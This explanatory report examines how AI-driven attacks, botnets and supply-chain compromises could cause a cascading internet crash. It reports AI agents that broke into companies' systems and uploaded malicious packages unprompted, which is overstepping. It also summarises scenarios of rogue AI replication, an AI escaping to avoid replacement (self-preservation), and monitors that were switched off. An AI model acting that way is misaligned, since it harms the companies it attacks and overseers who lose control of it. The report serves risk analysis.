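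The hidden campaign moved opinions on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant shift. The researchers estimated that it would change a hypothetical vote by about one percentage point, which was not distinguishable from zero. A single open conversation about the policy moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The hidden campaign was limited mainly by a lack of chances to bring up the subject. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the targeted people never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

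That obstacle would mostly disappear in a crash, because everyone would already be asking what was safe. A false warning also only has to get people who already want a safe phone to do something quickly, without changing anyone's opinion.

AI models are good at prompting that kind of act, at least in paid surveys. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, whose conversations with an AI model lasted seven minutes on average. The share who signed a real petition rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The effect was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause. Signing a petition is a small step, though, and the researchers paid people to stay and talk. The result plausibly applies to requests such as "install this now",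 but the experiments didn't test that.

People also face pressure from the group. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and AI agents described the same abstract shape to each other for 40 rounds. When a third of the members were agents, agreement was 23.1% weaker than in all-human groups. When three quarters were agents, agreement recovered, but the ideas in the final descriptions all came from the agents. People at first resisted wording they thought came from an AI, then gradually conformed. A group of worried phone owners would have much more at stake, so they might resist for longer or give in sooner.

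### False warnings and true ones

Phones would reject the signature on a hostile update, so someone using a fake account has to persuade people to go around the check, for instance by pasting a command or installing a program from a link. The fake Apple Support pages on Claude's website did this. According to Nolan, so did some of the 14 fake add-ons that researchers found on OpenClaw's download site within days, one of which reached the front page.

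The simplest false warning requires no malicious software. If someone uses thousands of fake accounts to claim that a new update is infected, people may leave a serious flaw unpatched. The claim would sound believable because some real updates have contained malicious code.

True warnings would also be harder to believe. Suppose attackers take over the accounts of Mira, who maintains the date-formatting package, and publish a poisoned version. She opens a new account to warn people. She looks like an impostor because the account has no history and she is using it to contradict her official account and demand urgent action. AI-run accounts could report her as a fake while others, posing as officials from a national cyber agency, declare the poisoned version safe. A handful of accounts was enough to pressure the maintainer of xz.

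If 20 true warnings and 180 false ones circulated on the same day and nobody could tell them apart, anyone who obeyed them all would be misled 180 times. Most people would probably ignore them all and miss the 20 real dangers, which is what an attacker who had poisoned a software package would want.

Automatic filters would silence some honest people. Suppose a detector catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 2% of humans. If 5% of accounts are bots, about 30% of the accounts it flags belong to humans. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people could also discredit someone by falsely calling them a bot, and that some attackers may welcome exposure of their fakes because it also spreads doubt. Harassment could drive away the people who remain, though there is still little evidence about harassment by AI agents. Matias (2026) expects more of it and was asking in November whether anyone was collecting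 examples.

### Proving that someone is human

Proof-of-personhood schemes try to give each human one credential, so that nobody can pose as many people. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), they rely on either biometrics or a person's ties to other people. The best-known biometric scheme is World, which OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, co-founded. According to Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, World's scanner, the Orb, photographs a person's eyes and face once. The person then receives a World ID.

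People can sell or lend such an ID after the scan. In 2023, sellers were offering iris scans for less than $30, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem*, though it isn't clear that the scans were genuine or worked. The company behind the IDs acknowledged several hundred cases of fraud. A scheme that allows some fraud could still be useful, because at $30 each, 100,000 identities would cost $3 million, more than 100 times the price of the same number of US phone codes.

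Coverage is a bigger problem, because a platform that silenced everyone without an ID today would silence nearly everyone. World was adding about 17,000 people a week, according to EMARKETER's *Biometric agent verification solution raises trust questions over OpenAI link*, and at that pace it would take more than 1,100 years to reach its target of a billion. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reports that World has since announced layoffs and plans to shrink in most of its markets.

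Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025) points out that people can change a leaked password but not an iris, so the loss of privacy can last a lifetime. INSS's *The Orb's Eye* warns that whoever controls such a system could shut whole groups out of public discussion. It also notes a proposal to let people delegate their World ID to AI agents, which would give a hostile agent a human's credentials.

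Ordinary identity checks don't need the special scanner, and they seem to deter bulk buyers. Fake accounts are expensive in Japan and Australia partly because of photo-ID rules. But millions of people have no identity documents, and Schroeder and colleagues note that real-name rules endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. They suggest letting people post anonymously after a check, with repeat checks to catch hijacked accounts.

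None of this would tell Mira's followers whether to believe her. They need to know that she is Mira, but a proof of personhood shows only that a human is there, and the people who hijacked her accounts are human too. A signature from a key her followers already knew would be better evidence, if the attackers hadn't copied it.

Small groups of people who know each other offline can check who they are talking to in simpler ways, such as a phone call or a question that only a friend could answer. There is some evidence that people are good at spotting AI in live conversation. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school pupils playing a game spotted AI players better than three language models did, though the models were fairly small. But private groups can spread rumours where outsiders can't see them, and anyone who steals a member's account inherits the group's trust.

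Warnings passed by phone are also slow. Suppose each person who hears Mira's warning phones three others within two hours, and nobody gets two calls. After four hours, roughly as long as the ChainDrop worm spent publishing poisoned packages, only 13 people would know, including Mira. After 20 hours, the warning could reach about 88,000 people.

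## Phones, routers, televisions, cars and other everyday devices

People can warn each other by phone only if their phones work. Phones, routers, televisions and cars all contain computers now, and manufacturers can usually change the software on them remotely.

### Three ways a device can fail

A bad update can arrive through the maker's own channel, with the right signature on it. In November 2023, the electric-car company Rivian sent out the wrong version of an update, and the screens in about 3% of its cars stopped working. An attacker who controlled such a channel could send a bad update on purpose. This may already have happened to Totolink, which makes cheap routers. Krebs on Security (2025) cites the security company XLab, whose unnamed sources say that criminals broke into a Totolink update server in April 2025. The criminals allegedly used it to add routers to Aisuru, a botnet (a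 large group of hijacked devices under one controller).

Attackers can also get in through unpatched flaws, and some devices will never get a patch. Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed machines, describes a flaw in AVTECH security cameras that lets strangers run commands on them. AVTECH no longer supports those models, so the only sure remedy is to take them off the internet.

A device with nothing wrong with it can also stop working if it loses the remote service it depends on. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business cut off Eight Sleep, which sells mattress covers that heat and cool the sleeper. Some owners couldn't turn the heat down because the controls ran through the company's servers. During a catastrophic failure of AI development, companies might switch off healthy servers as a precaution, as GitHub did with Microsoft's repositories, and this would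 disable devices that no attacker had touched.

An owner can't easily tell these failures apart. If a security camera shows no picture, the cause could be a bad update, an intruder or a missing server. Experts can be unsure at first too. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for more than a fifth of the web, had an outage in November 2025 that initially looked like an attack by Aisuru, according to IDM's *DDoS attack surge threatens critical infrastructure*. The cause was a fault inside Cloudflare.

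### Who can update what

Individual models vary a lot, but these are the usual arrangements:

| Device | Who can update it | How it checks updates | How long support lasts | What the owner would notice after a hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | The maker, sometimes after the mobile network approves; app makers through the store | Maker's signature, at installation and again at each start | Seven years for recent Google and Samsung flagships, often two to four for older cheap models | Often nothing; perhaps heat or a short battery life |
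| Computer | Microsoft, Apple or a Linux supplier, plus the maker of each program | Signature for the operating system; other programs vary | About ten years for Windows 10, often seven or eight for a Mac | Crashes, a security warning or nothing |
| Home router | The internet provider or the maker; some owners have to start the update themselves | Signature on better models; some cheap ones check very little | A few years to about ten, often with no announced end date | Slow internet or nothing |
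| Television, streaming box or camera | The maker, plus app makers on televisions | Signature on well-known brands; unreliable on unbranded devices | A few years, sometimes none at all | Usually nothing |
| Car | The maker over the mobile network, or a dealer | Signature on modern cars | No common limit, and cars often outlast it | A blank screen or warning light; at worst, loss of power |
| Medical device | The maker, usually through a hospital or clinic | Varies, and older devices may have weak checks | Hospitals often use a device for ten years or more, sometimes past the end of support | An alarm, a wrong reading or nothing |

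Hijackers usually want the device to keep working, because an owner who notices a problem might unplug it. A television can relay a criminal's traffic and still show films normally.

Software support often ends long before the hardware wears out. When Microsoft stopped free standard support for Windows 10 in October 2025, roughly two in five Windows computers still ran it, although owners could sign up for further security patches. Old routers are a more attractive target because they are always on and rarely checked. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) describes a Canadian operation, made public in June, against botnets on unsupported Cisco, Netgear and Ubiquiti routers, which government-backed spies can use as hidden footholds.

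Some people put off updates they could install because, as with medical devices, the update itself can be risky. In 2017, the US company Abbott released an update for pacemakers to fix flaws that could have let someone nearby change their settings. About 465,000 people in the United States had an affected pacemaker. To get the update, they had to visit a clinic, where staff held a wand over the chest for about three minutes. Abbott's past experience suggested that 0.003% of devices would stop working completely, or about 14 if everyone had the update. Nobody had reported an attack on a patient, so doctors had to weigh the small, known risk of device failure against a risk of attack that nobody could measure.

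### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The best evidence of what happens when many computers fail at once comes from an accident. CrowdStrike sells a program called Falcon that monitors a company's computers for attacks. The company sends Falcon small files of detection rules, often several times a day, to keep up with new attacks. On 19 July 2024, one of these files made Falcon try to read a 21st item in a list that had only 20. Falcon runs inside the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

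CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but it had already affected about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The effects were much larger than that share suggests because CrowdStrike's customers include airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres.

To repair a computer, someone only had to start it in a restricted mode and delete one file. But the affected computers couldn't download a fix because they couldn't start normally. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explains that staff had to repair each machine by hand unless they could find a way to automate the work. Many also had to look up a 48-digit recovery key because the disk was encrypted. If each repair took 15 minutes, fixing all 8.5 million devices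 would take about 2.1 million hours, or more than 1,000 years of full-time work for one person. The true total was lower, since some machines recovered after several restarts and Microsoft released a USB tool that did part of the repair.

CrowdStrike reported on 25 July, six days after the outage, that 97% of the affected software was running again. In *Four lessons Microsoft customers can learn from the CrowdStrike meltdown*, Foley (2024) had expected the full clean-up to take weeks or even months. Both could be right, because the remaining 3% would have been about 250,000 machines. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its loss at around $500 million.

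All of this happened with an honest supplier that knew the cause within hours. A hostile update would be worse in several ways:

- It could run quietly for weeks and steal credentials before anyone saw a problem.
- Deleting one file wouldn't be enough. Staff would have to wipe each machine and install everything again from a known-good copy. At two hours each, 8.5 million machines would take 17 million hours.
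- The supplier's instructions would come from a company that attackers had just broken into. Even in 2024, criminals were offering fake CrowdStrike repairs within a day or so.
- It could damage a device beyond repair by software.

The last of these has happened to routers. Over three days in October 2023, malware disabled more than 600,000 routers belonging to customers of one US internet provider, which had to replace them. Researchers at the network company Lumen, who reported the case in 2024, could not work out how the attackers got in or why they did it.

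### Televisions hijacked before anyone buys them

A new device can come with malware already installed, though most people assume that it is clean. In late October 2026, Google and several partners broke up XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million television boxes, which connect a television to streaming services. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes with high confidence that the boxes' manufacturer, the Chinese company Videostrong, built the malware in and sold criminals access to its customers.

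Videostrong, a TV box maker, made certified Android devices, which have to pass Google's security tests. It got round the tests by loading malicious code only after a box first started up, according to IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026). The malware could then capture the screen, enter keystrokes and install apps without asking the owner. It also turned off Android's check for harmful apps. If the owner removed the malware, the box reinstalled it at the next restart from storage that Videostrong had set aside. Google has since changed its tests and banned Videostrong from making certified devices.

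Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that the affected products included telehealth devices, karaoke machines and advertising screens. Videostrong's customers also ran malware on devices from other makers, so Google expects that shutting down the customers' servers will cut them off from at least 10 million more devices.

The money comes largely from "residential proxies", services that let customers send traffic through someone else's home connection. The traffic appears to come from an ordinary household instead of a criminal or a company copying a website's pages in bulk. Some of the demand comes from AI projects collecting text and pictures for training. These proxies also make fake accounts harder to detect.

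XCPE is one of several such networks:

- BADBOX 2.0 had compromised more than 10 million devices by July 2025, according to Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025). They ran a free version of Android without Google's protections. FBI's *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity* (2025) lists projectors, digital picture frames and add-on entertainment systems for cars among them. Criminals infected some before sale and others during set-up, when the device required the owner to download an app.
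- Popa used millions of television boxes over four years, Krebs on Security reported in June 2026.
- GreedyRat, a newer botnet, has more than 100,000 television boxes active each day, according to The Hacker News' *GreedyRat Botnet Turns Hijacked Android TV Boxes Into Cash* (2026).

The totals overlap, since one box can belong to several botnets, so adding them up would exaggerate the number of victims.

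The way Kimwolf spread puts other devices in the home at risk. A router normally blocks strangers from contacting the devices behind it. But a proxy on a television box is already behind the router, and many proxy services had a flaw that let their customers reach other devices on the same home network. Kimwolf's operators used this flaw to infect more than 2 million devices. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Ben Brundage, whose company Synthient studies proxies, bought some of the most commonly infected models and found that nearly all had left the factory with a powerful control feature for programmers switched on.

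The FBI advises people to be suspicious of unfamiliar brands, boxes that promise free films and any device that asks them to turn off Android's app check. This is good advice, but it wouldn't have caught every XCPE box. A YouTube channel with nearly 17 million subscribers endorsed MECOOL, a popular brand that carried the malware.

### What the floods can knock offline

Besides relaying traffic, hijacked devices can together flood one target with junk data until it can't answer anyone else, which is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. In October 2025, Aisuru's operators briefly reached 29.6 terabits per second. Later that year, Cloudflare recorded an attack of 31.4 terabits per second, which PC Gamer's *'An unprecedented bombardment'* (2026) attributes to Aisuru and Kimwolf.

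If about 300,000 devices produced the October flood, as one estimate of Aisuru's size suggests, each sent nearly 100 megabits per second, roughly what a good home connection can upload. Cloudflare (2026) gives a scale for comparison:

| Size of flood | What it can do | Devices needed at 100 megabits per second each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | Overwhelm a server or website | 1 |
| 100 gigabits per second | Knock most unprotected data centres offline | 1,000 |
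| 1 terabit per second or more | Strain even major internet infrastructure | 10,000 |

Other estimates of Aisuru's size range from 1 to 4 million devices. If those are right, each device sent only 7 to 30 megabits per second, and the numbers in the last column should be several times higher, though still far smaller than the number of devices criminals control.

Most of the targets so far have been game servers, but the attacks also disrupt other networks. TCPShield, which protects more than 50,000 Minecraft servers, lost its network supplier after an attack in October 2025 because the floods had been congesting the supplier's connections in Miami for weeks. Netscout, which sells protection against floods, found that the traffic leaving hijacked home devices had seriously disrupted home and mobile broadband and made parts of large network routers fail. In October 2016, an earlier botnet called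 Mirai attacked Dyn, a company that many websites relied on to help browsers find their numerical addresses. Twitter, Netflix and many other sites became unreachable for much of the day.

Cloudflare's network has a capacity of 500 terabits per second, about 16 times the largest recorded flood of attack traffic. Ten million devices sending 100 megabits per second each would produce twice that capacity. But much of the traffic would never reach its target, because it would overload the devices' own internet providers first. To most people, a flood that size would look like a general failure of the internet, including in places that nobody was attacking.

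Police have had some success against these botnets. In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two others, which together had hijacked more than 3 million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. Cloudflare (2026) counted 251 attacks above 1 terabit per second in the third quarter, down from 805 in the second, and suggests that this operation may be the reason. But the number had risen sixfold from 130 in the first quarter, just after the police acted, so the timing doesn't fit that explanation well.

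Seizing a botnet's control servers leaves the devices as vulnerable as before. When US authorities dismantled a botnet called Rapper Bot in August 2025, the operators of another botnet, Aisuru, quickly took over many of the infected devices. Roland Dobbins, an engineer at Netscout, told Krebs on Security that after an owner cleans such a device, someone else usually hijacks it within minutes of it going back online.

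Published accounts of these botnets describe people using conventional tools. AI could worsen the problem by finding flaws in thousands of cheap device models that no researcher has examined. The Toronto worm also broke into simulated cameras and printers.

### What limits the damage

Attackers find it hard to make malware survive in the deepest layer of software on a phone or modern computer. The first program the device runs at startup sits in memory that nobody can rewrite, or that accepts only signed changes. It checks the signature on the next program before running it, that program checks the one after, and so on up to the operating system. If someone has altered one of these programs, the device refuses to start or falls back on a clean copy. Apple also approves each system update for the individual iPhone, which stops an attacker from reinstalling an old version with known flaws.

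Locked start-up code lets the owner recover an infected phone, since wiping it removes most malware. It does not protect against the maker, who holds the signing key, or against anyone who learns to forge the maker's signatures. Many television boxes and cheap routers have no such lock.

**Staged updates** protect mainly against mistakes. The maker sends a new version to perhaps 1% of devices and waits for complaints before sending it to the rest. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of those 8.5 million machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike did stage new versions of its Falcon software, but it sent detection files to everyone at once because they were meant to arrive quickly. After the outage, it began staging those too. An attacker can get around staging by making a hostile update behave normally until it has reached every device. Staging also delays urgent patches.

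Carmakers try to separate the entertainment screen from the brakes, steering and engine by putting a small computer between them that passes on only certain messages. Rivian's drivers could still drive when their screens went blank. But in 2015, two researchers miles away hacked into a Jeep through its entertainment system and cut its power while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. The maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Ten years later, a routine update to the connected services of some hybrid Jeeps made them lose power, in some cases while people were driving.

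Separating the systems inside a car also doesn't protect it from the maker's own servers, which can send commands to every car. In 2024, researchers found a flaw in a Kia website that would have let them unlock, start and track any of millions of cars if they knew its number plate. Kia fixed the flaw before they published.

Finally, devices differ, which limits how far one fault or attack can spread. The CrowdStrike file had no effect on Macs or Linux machines, so a hospital with a mixture could keep some of its systems running. An exploit for one brand of router usually fails on another. But there is less variety than the number of brands suggests, because many share Android, Linux or the same factory's software. Videostrong's malware, for example, turned up in boxes that a separate company sold as MECOOL. Variety is also less of an obstacle to attackers who use AI to adapt an attack to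 each device model.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is the broadest attempt to make device makers responsible for security after the sale. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to a network, and its first duties for manufacturers took effect on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72, according to DLA Piper (2026). Manufacturers file both reports through one website run by the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA, *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*). The duty also covers products already on the market, according to Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026).

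If several makers reported strange updates on the same morning, officials could see the pattern a day or more before the public did. But the rule depends on the maker knowing about the problem and being honest about it, and Videostrong, for example, would have had to report itself.

The duties that would prevent such problems come later. From 11 December 2027, makers will have to assess new products against security requirements before selling them, as Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) explains. They will also have to:

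- design products to be secure when they leave the factory
- provide security updates for at least five years, unless people would normally use the product for less time
- tell buyers when support will end
- put the CE mark on the product to declare that it meets the rules.

Most makers can do the assessment themselves, but Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* notes that some products that matter most for security may need an outside assessor. For the most serious breaches, national authorities can fine companies up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

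The Act leaves out cars and most medical devices, which have their own EU rules. Since June 2025, a separate EU rule has set the standard for new phones and tablets at five years of updates after sales end.

The Act's product rules don't apply to devices that makers put on the market before December 2027, unless the maker later changes them substantially. Someone who buys a cheap camera this Christmas may still be using it in 2036, and without such a change the Act won't require its maker to patch it.

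## How the failures could combine, and how likely that is

A camera that is never patched, a stolen password or a poisoned package does limited harm by itself. GitHub, npm and the phone makers have repaired many such faults while the systems around them kept working. In a crash, several of those systems would fail within the same few weeks, and engineers would doubt the tools they needed for the repairs.

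### A worked scenario

In this invented example, a criminal group in 2027 downloads an open-weight model that is about as good at hacking as the best models of late 2026. The group removes the model's safeguards, runs several hundred AI agents on rented and stolen computers, and tells them to steal cryptocurrency, without intending to break the internet.

| When | What happens | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
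| Hour 1 | The agents use credentials they have spent weeks collecting from programmers' computers and build systems | Already seen: attackers have hijacked thousands of GitHub accounts |
| Hour 1 | They publish poisoned versions of 300 packages from 60 unrelated maintainers | Without precedent: ChainDrop started from one maintainer |
| Day 1 | Each package carries different malicious code, so researchers can't search for a shared fingerprint | Shown in a test, in part: the Toronto worm adapted its attack to each machine |
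| Day 1 | A security company builds one of the packages into an update, signs it and sends it to customers | Already seen: SolarWinds did this unknowingly |
| Day 1 | npm, PyPI and GitHub all stop accepting new releases while they investigate | Without precedent: GitHub has disabled 73 repositories at once, but not the whole site |
| Week 1 | Thousands of publishers replace their certificates | Without precedent: OpenAI has done it twice, but alone |
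| Week 1 | Fake accounts call clean updates infected and offer hostile "repairs" | Already seen on a small scale: criminals offered fake CrowdStrike repairs |
| Week 1 | Many people refuse every update, so other criminals exploit flaws that already have patches | Without precedent on this scale |
| Month 3 | A copy that everyone missed starts the attack again | Shown in a test: this happened in the Toronto experiment |
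| Month 3 | Most systems work, but many companies still can't show that theirs are clean | Without precedent |

AI agents have already uploaded malicious code to a package registry without anyone asking them to. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic checked its own tests and found that its models had got into three companies' systems. Two of the companies didn't know until Anthropic told them. According to Techlore's *OpenAI's Hacking Story Got Worse*, one of the models uploaded a malicious Python package to a public registry and compromised 15 machines. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) mentions that OpenAI's agents also attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious software to it.

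A list of ten steps can look convincing and still describe something unlikely. If each step had a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all ten happening would be about 3% (0.7¹⁰). That isn't an estimate of the chance of a crash, because a crash wouldn't need all ten steps and could start in other ways.

The failure could start at an AI company, for instance, with agents that nobody had told to attack anything. The first hours might look the same from outside, but the company could switch the agents off once it realised they were its own, which took OpenAI nine days in July.

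### A household, a hospital and a software company

A family would probably notice nothing on the first day, because their phones would still run the apps they installed last month. On the second or third day, their bank might switch off its app as a precaution. By the end of the week, they would have received one message with instructions to update the app, another with instructions not to update anything, and a third with an offer of a tool to check their phones. Waiting would be a sensible response to all three, though it would leave known flaws in their router unfixed. Three months later, they would most likely still have their money, have new passwords, and be unsure whether their television box was safe.

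The hospital has to decide on the first day whether to disconnect its computers. If its security program came from the company that sent the hostile update, every computer running that program is suspect. Disconnecting them forces staff to use paper records and cancel operations, but leaving them connected gives an intruder more time.

How long the hospital's disruption lasts depends largely on its preparation. Suppose it has 6,000 computers and 20 people who can rebuild them. If each computer takes two hours and everyone works ten hours a day, the job would take 60 days. With a known-good copy of everything and a tool that cut the work to five minutes per computer, it would take two and a half days. An executive at CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, told Insurance Times that the ability to recover may come to matter more than prevention in determining how much an interrupted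 business loses.

The software company's build system may have installed a poisoned package in the first hour. The company stops its releases and starts replacing credentials. Its 200 programmers hold 20 credentials each, so it has 4,000 to replace, and any new ones created on an infected laptop are stolen too. It has to clean the laptops first, but that requires software it trusts. By the end of the week, the company has clean machines but can't get new packages because the registries are closed. In month 3 it is releasing software again, built from package versions that predate the attack, and its customers are asking for proof that the software is safe.

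### How local faults turn into general distrust

Each of these victims is in trouble because of something it shares with the others. The most direct link is a credential that opens several systems. A programmer's GitHub token may let its holder change code, publish a package and reach a cloud account, so if it is stolen, systems at three organisations can no longer be trusted.

The problem spreads through shared dependencies to people who have never heard of the programmer. This worries insurers because they normally rely on their customers having accidents at different times. If a thousand shops each have a 1% chance of a fire in a year, an insurer can expect about ten fires. If the same shops rely on one cloud company, the insurer may get no outage claims for years and then a thousand in one day.

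Security tools form a third link. A company that doubts its software packages would normally scan them, but in this scenario the scanner itself has received a malicious update. Because security tools need deep access to a computer, keeping the scanner may leave an intruder in control of the machine, while removing it leaves the machine unprotected. The company could ask a second security firm for help, but many other companies would be asking at the same time, and the firm might not be able to help them all.

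Suspicion can spread without any of these links, and faster than any infection. A warning affects everyone who reads it, not just those whose machines run the poisoned package. Suppose 200,000 companies use some version of an affected package and can't immediately tell whether they ran the hostile code, but only 2,000 did. If all 200,000 stop their releases, 99% of them will have stopped with nothing wrong. If specialists can clear 10,000 companies a week, clearing them all will take 20 weeks.

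Insurers plan for queues of this kind. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has disaster scenarios for 2026 in which a single event affects about 20% of all cyber policies. *Are cyber insurers ready to respond to a truly catastrophic cyber event?* (2026) estimates that this would mean one to two million claims worldwide. If each claim took ten hours of specialist work, 1.5 million claims would keep about 8,000 people busy for a year.

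### Why AI research would stop too

AI researchers get their code the same way Mira's bank does. They install Python packages from PyPI, keep their work on GitHub and download models and datasets from Hugging Face. Hugging Face is especially exposed because its servers run models and code uploaded by strangers. Martin Alderson describes its "enormous attack surface" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *The first known runaway AI agent*).

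A milder version of this happened in the summer of 2026, when two AI companies paused some training while the registries were all open. OpenAI halted a significant number of training runs in August because its next model might have reached a critical level of hacking skill. OpenAI also expected new safeguards to add about 20% to the computing needed for some work, which would turn a 50-day job into a 60-day one on the same machines (JC's AI Digest, 2026). Anthropic temporarily paused some training too (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*).

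In a crash, the labs would have further reasons to stop. Each would need to find out whether its own agents were involved, which means reading a huge number of transcripts, probably with the help of a model that might itself have taken part. Each would also have to check whether anyone had tampered with a model during training. Researchers can compare a finished model's fingerprint with an earlier record, but this doesn't work for a model that was still changing when the attack began, because there is no record of a finished version.

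The stop would be uneven. Large labs can keep private copies of the packages they use, so a training run already under way could continue if its machines were clean. A university group that downloads everything afresh would be stuck until the registries reopened. Governments and companies would want AI models to search for hostile code, so they would push hard to keep using existing models even while training new ones was on hold. That seems a reasonable compromise as long as the labs can show that those models predate the attack.

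### What earlier scenarios predicted

Several writers have imagined something like this in detail. *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, includes a story called "Decentralised mayhem". The *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* is an alternative version of *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast in which one company's AI systems become more intelligent than people. A companion piece to the timeline is about what would happen if Agent-4, one of the most advanced of those systems, escaped.

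| Scenario | Cause | Speed | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Decentralised mayhem" (CFG) | Researchers remove the safeguards from an open-weight model in December 2027 | Automated attacks overwhelm small companies and local governments within months | By mid-2029, better defences, new laws and constant vigilance |
| *Rogue Replication Timeline* | A developer openly releases a capable model in mid-2026, and people set copies loose | About 100,000 copies by November 2026 and a million by early 2027 | Two blocs of countries share power under a treaty |
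| The Agent-4 breakout | Agent-4 learns in October 2027 that its makers plan to replace it, and escapes | The escape is sudden, but Agent-4 then probably lies low | Open, with Agent-4 trying to build its own successor |

The timeline's dates for mid-2026 have now passed. It was roughly right about when AI agents would first get out of control in public view, and about agents gathering in online communities. It also predicted that AI would be able to copy itself between computers by early 2026, and the Toronto team published its worm in June. But no public evidence has emerged of anything like 100,000 AI copies running on the internet on their own.

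Rogue AIs would probably find it harder to make money than they do in the timeline, where 70% of the copies earn it through legal or illegal work and spend most of it on renting more computing power. A real copy of an open model would have to compete for customers and GPUs with companies that run better models more cheaply. The timeline's rogue AIs are also only about as good at hacking as human professionals, and most of their attacks on infrastructure fail. The strongest real models are better at hacking, but their makers control access to them.

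CFG's scenario assumes that AI progress stalls in 2026 and resumes a year later, which is already out of date. The cause it describes is still plausible, because open-weight models have been months behind the best closed ones. The attackers succeed through the number of their attacks and aren't especially clever. Some of the worst losses come when US authorities respond by shutting down thousands of compromised servers, which causes billions of dollars in damage.

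The Agent-4 piece compares four older stories, two of which end in an AI takeover. In the story closest to a crash, by the economist Samuel Hammond, a few weak AIs leak onto the internet. Websites then require users to prove they are human, people move their conversations to private channels, and countries take control of their own networks. Agent-4 would have good reason to avoid notice, because people who knew it had escaped might shut down GPUs everywhere.

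One short story describes a more extreme case, in which a virus burns out every computer on the internet in a single night and does it again whenever people build a new network, so society goes back to living as it did in the 1950s. Malware can ruin some devices, but nothing on record comes close to that. Real attackers, unlike the virus in the story, also nearly always need the network they would be destroying.

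### What stops a cascade

The registry worms of 2025 and 2026 spread quickly for a few hours and then stopped. A worm's reproduction number, R, helps to explain this. For a registry worm it is roughly

R = fresh installs per hour × hours live × share of those machines that hold new publishing credentials

Suppose one publisher's poisoned packages stay up for three hours and get 400 new installs an hour, and one machine in 2,000 holds publishing credentials that the worm hasn't already stolen. Then R is 0.6, and the outbreak shrinks. If the packages stayed up for 12 hours, R would be 2.4, and the outbreak would grow.

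Different defences reduce each part of the formula. Fixed versions and lock files reduce the number of fresh installs, and quick detection reduces the hours a worm has to spread. Short-lived credentials, and npm's decision in May to cancel the riskier old ones, reduce the share of machines worth infecting. That share also falls as a worm spreads, which probably slowed ChainDrop once it had taken over a few large publishers. Security companies also found ChainDrop quickly, partly because its files were nearly identical.

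The attackers in the worked scenario weaken two of these brakes by starting in 60 places and varying their code. They can't do much about fixed versions, or about a bank that waits a week before accepting any new release.

Luck has also limited the damage from past attacks. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied the two most damaging worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Before doing its damage, WannaCry checked whether a nonsense web address existed, and stopped if it did. About seven hours into the attack, a researcher registered the address, which stopped most of the damage. By then the worm had infected about 230,000 computers, and the number was doubling every 1.2 hours. At that rate, it would have reached 24 million after eight more hours if every possible target had been vulnerable.

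Halstead and Righetti don't believe the higher figures that this method produces. A worm's spread slows as it runs out of targets and owners disconnect their machines. Costs also don't rise in proportion to infections, because a company with a tenth of its computers infected may already have had to shut for the day. But an attacker could keep a worm harmless until it had spread widely, which would give defenders much less time to react.

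Monitoring can catch a failure quickly only if it is running. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that OpenAI had monitors that read its agents' reasoning, but they weren't running while the agents were being tested. If they had been, they would have alerted OpenAI's security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Differences between systems and scarce computing power also limit how far a failure can spread. CrowdStrike's faulty file did not affect Macs, and a worm that carries its own AI model needs a powerful GPU for every ten or so machines it controls. Both limits are likely to weaken as models get smaller and better at adapting attacks to different systems.

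The last restraint on attackers is their own interest. A criminal who breaks the internet can't use it to collect a ransom. "Someone would only crash the internet if they wanted to do that," the computer scientist Peter Bentley told Science Focus. The magazine adds that hostile states and terrorists might want to.

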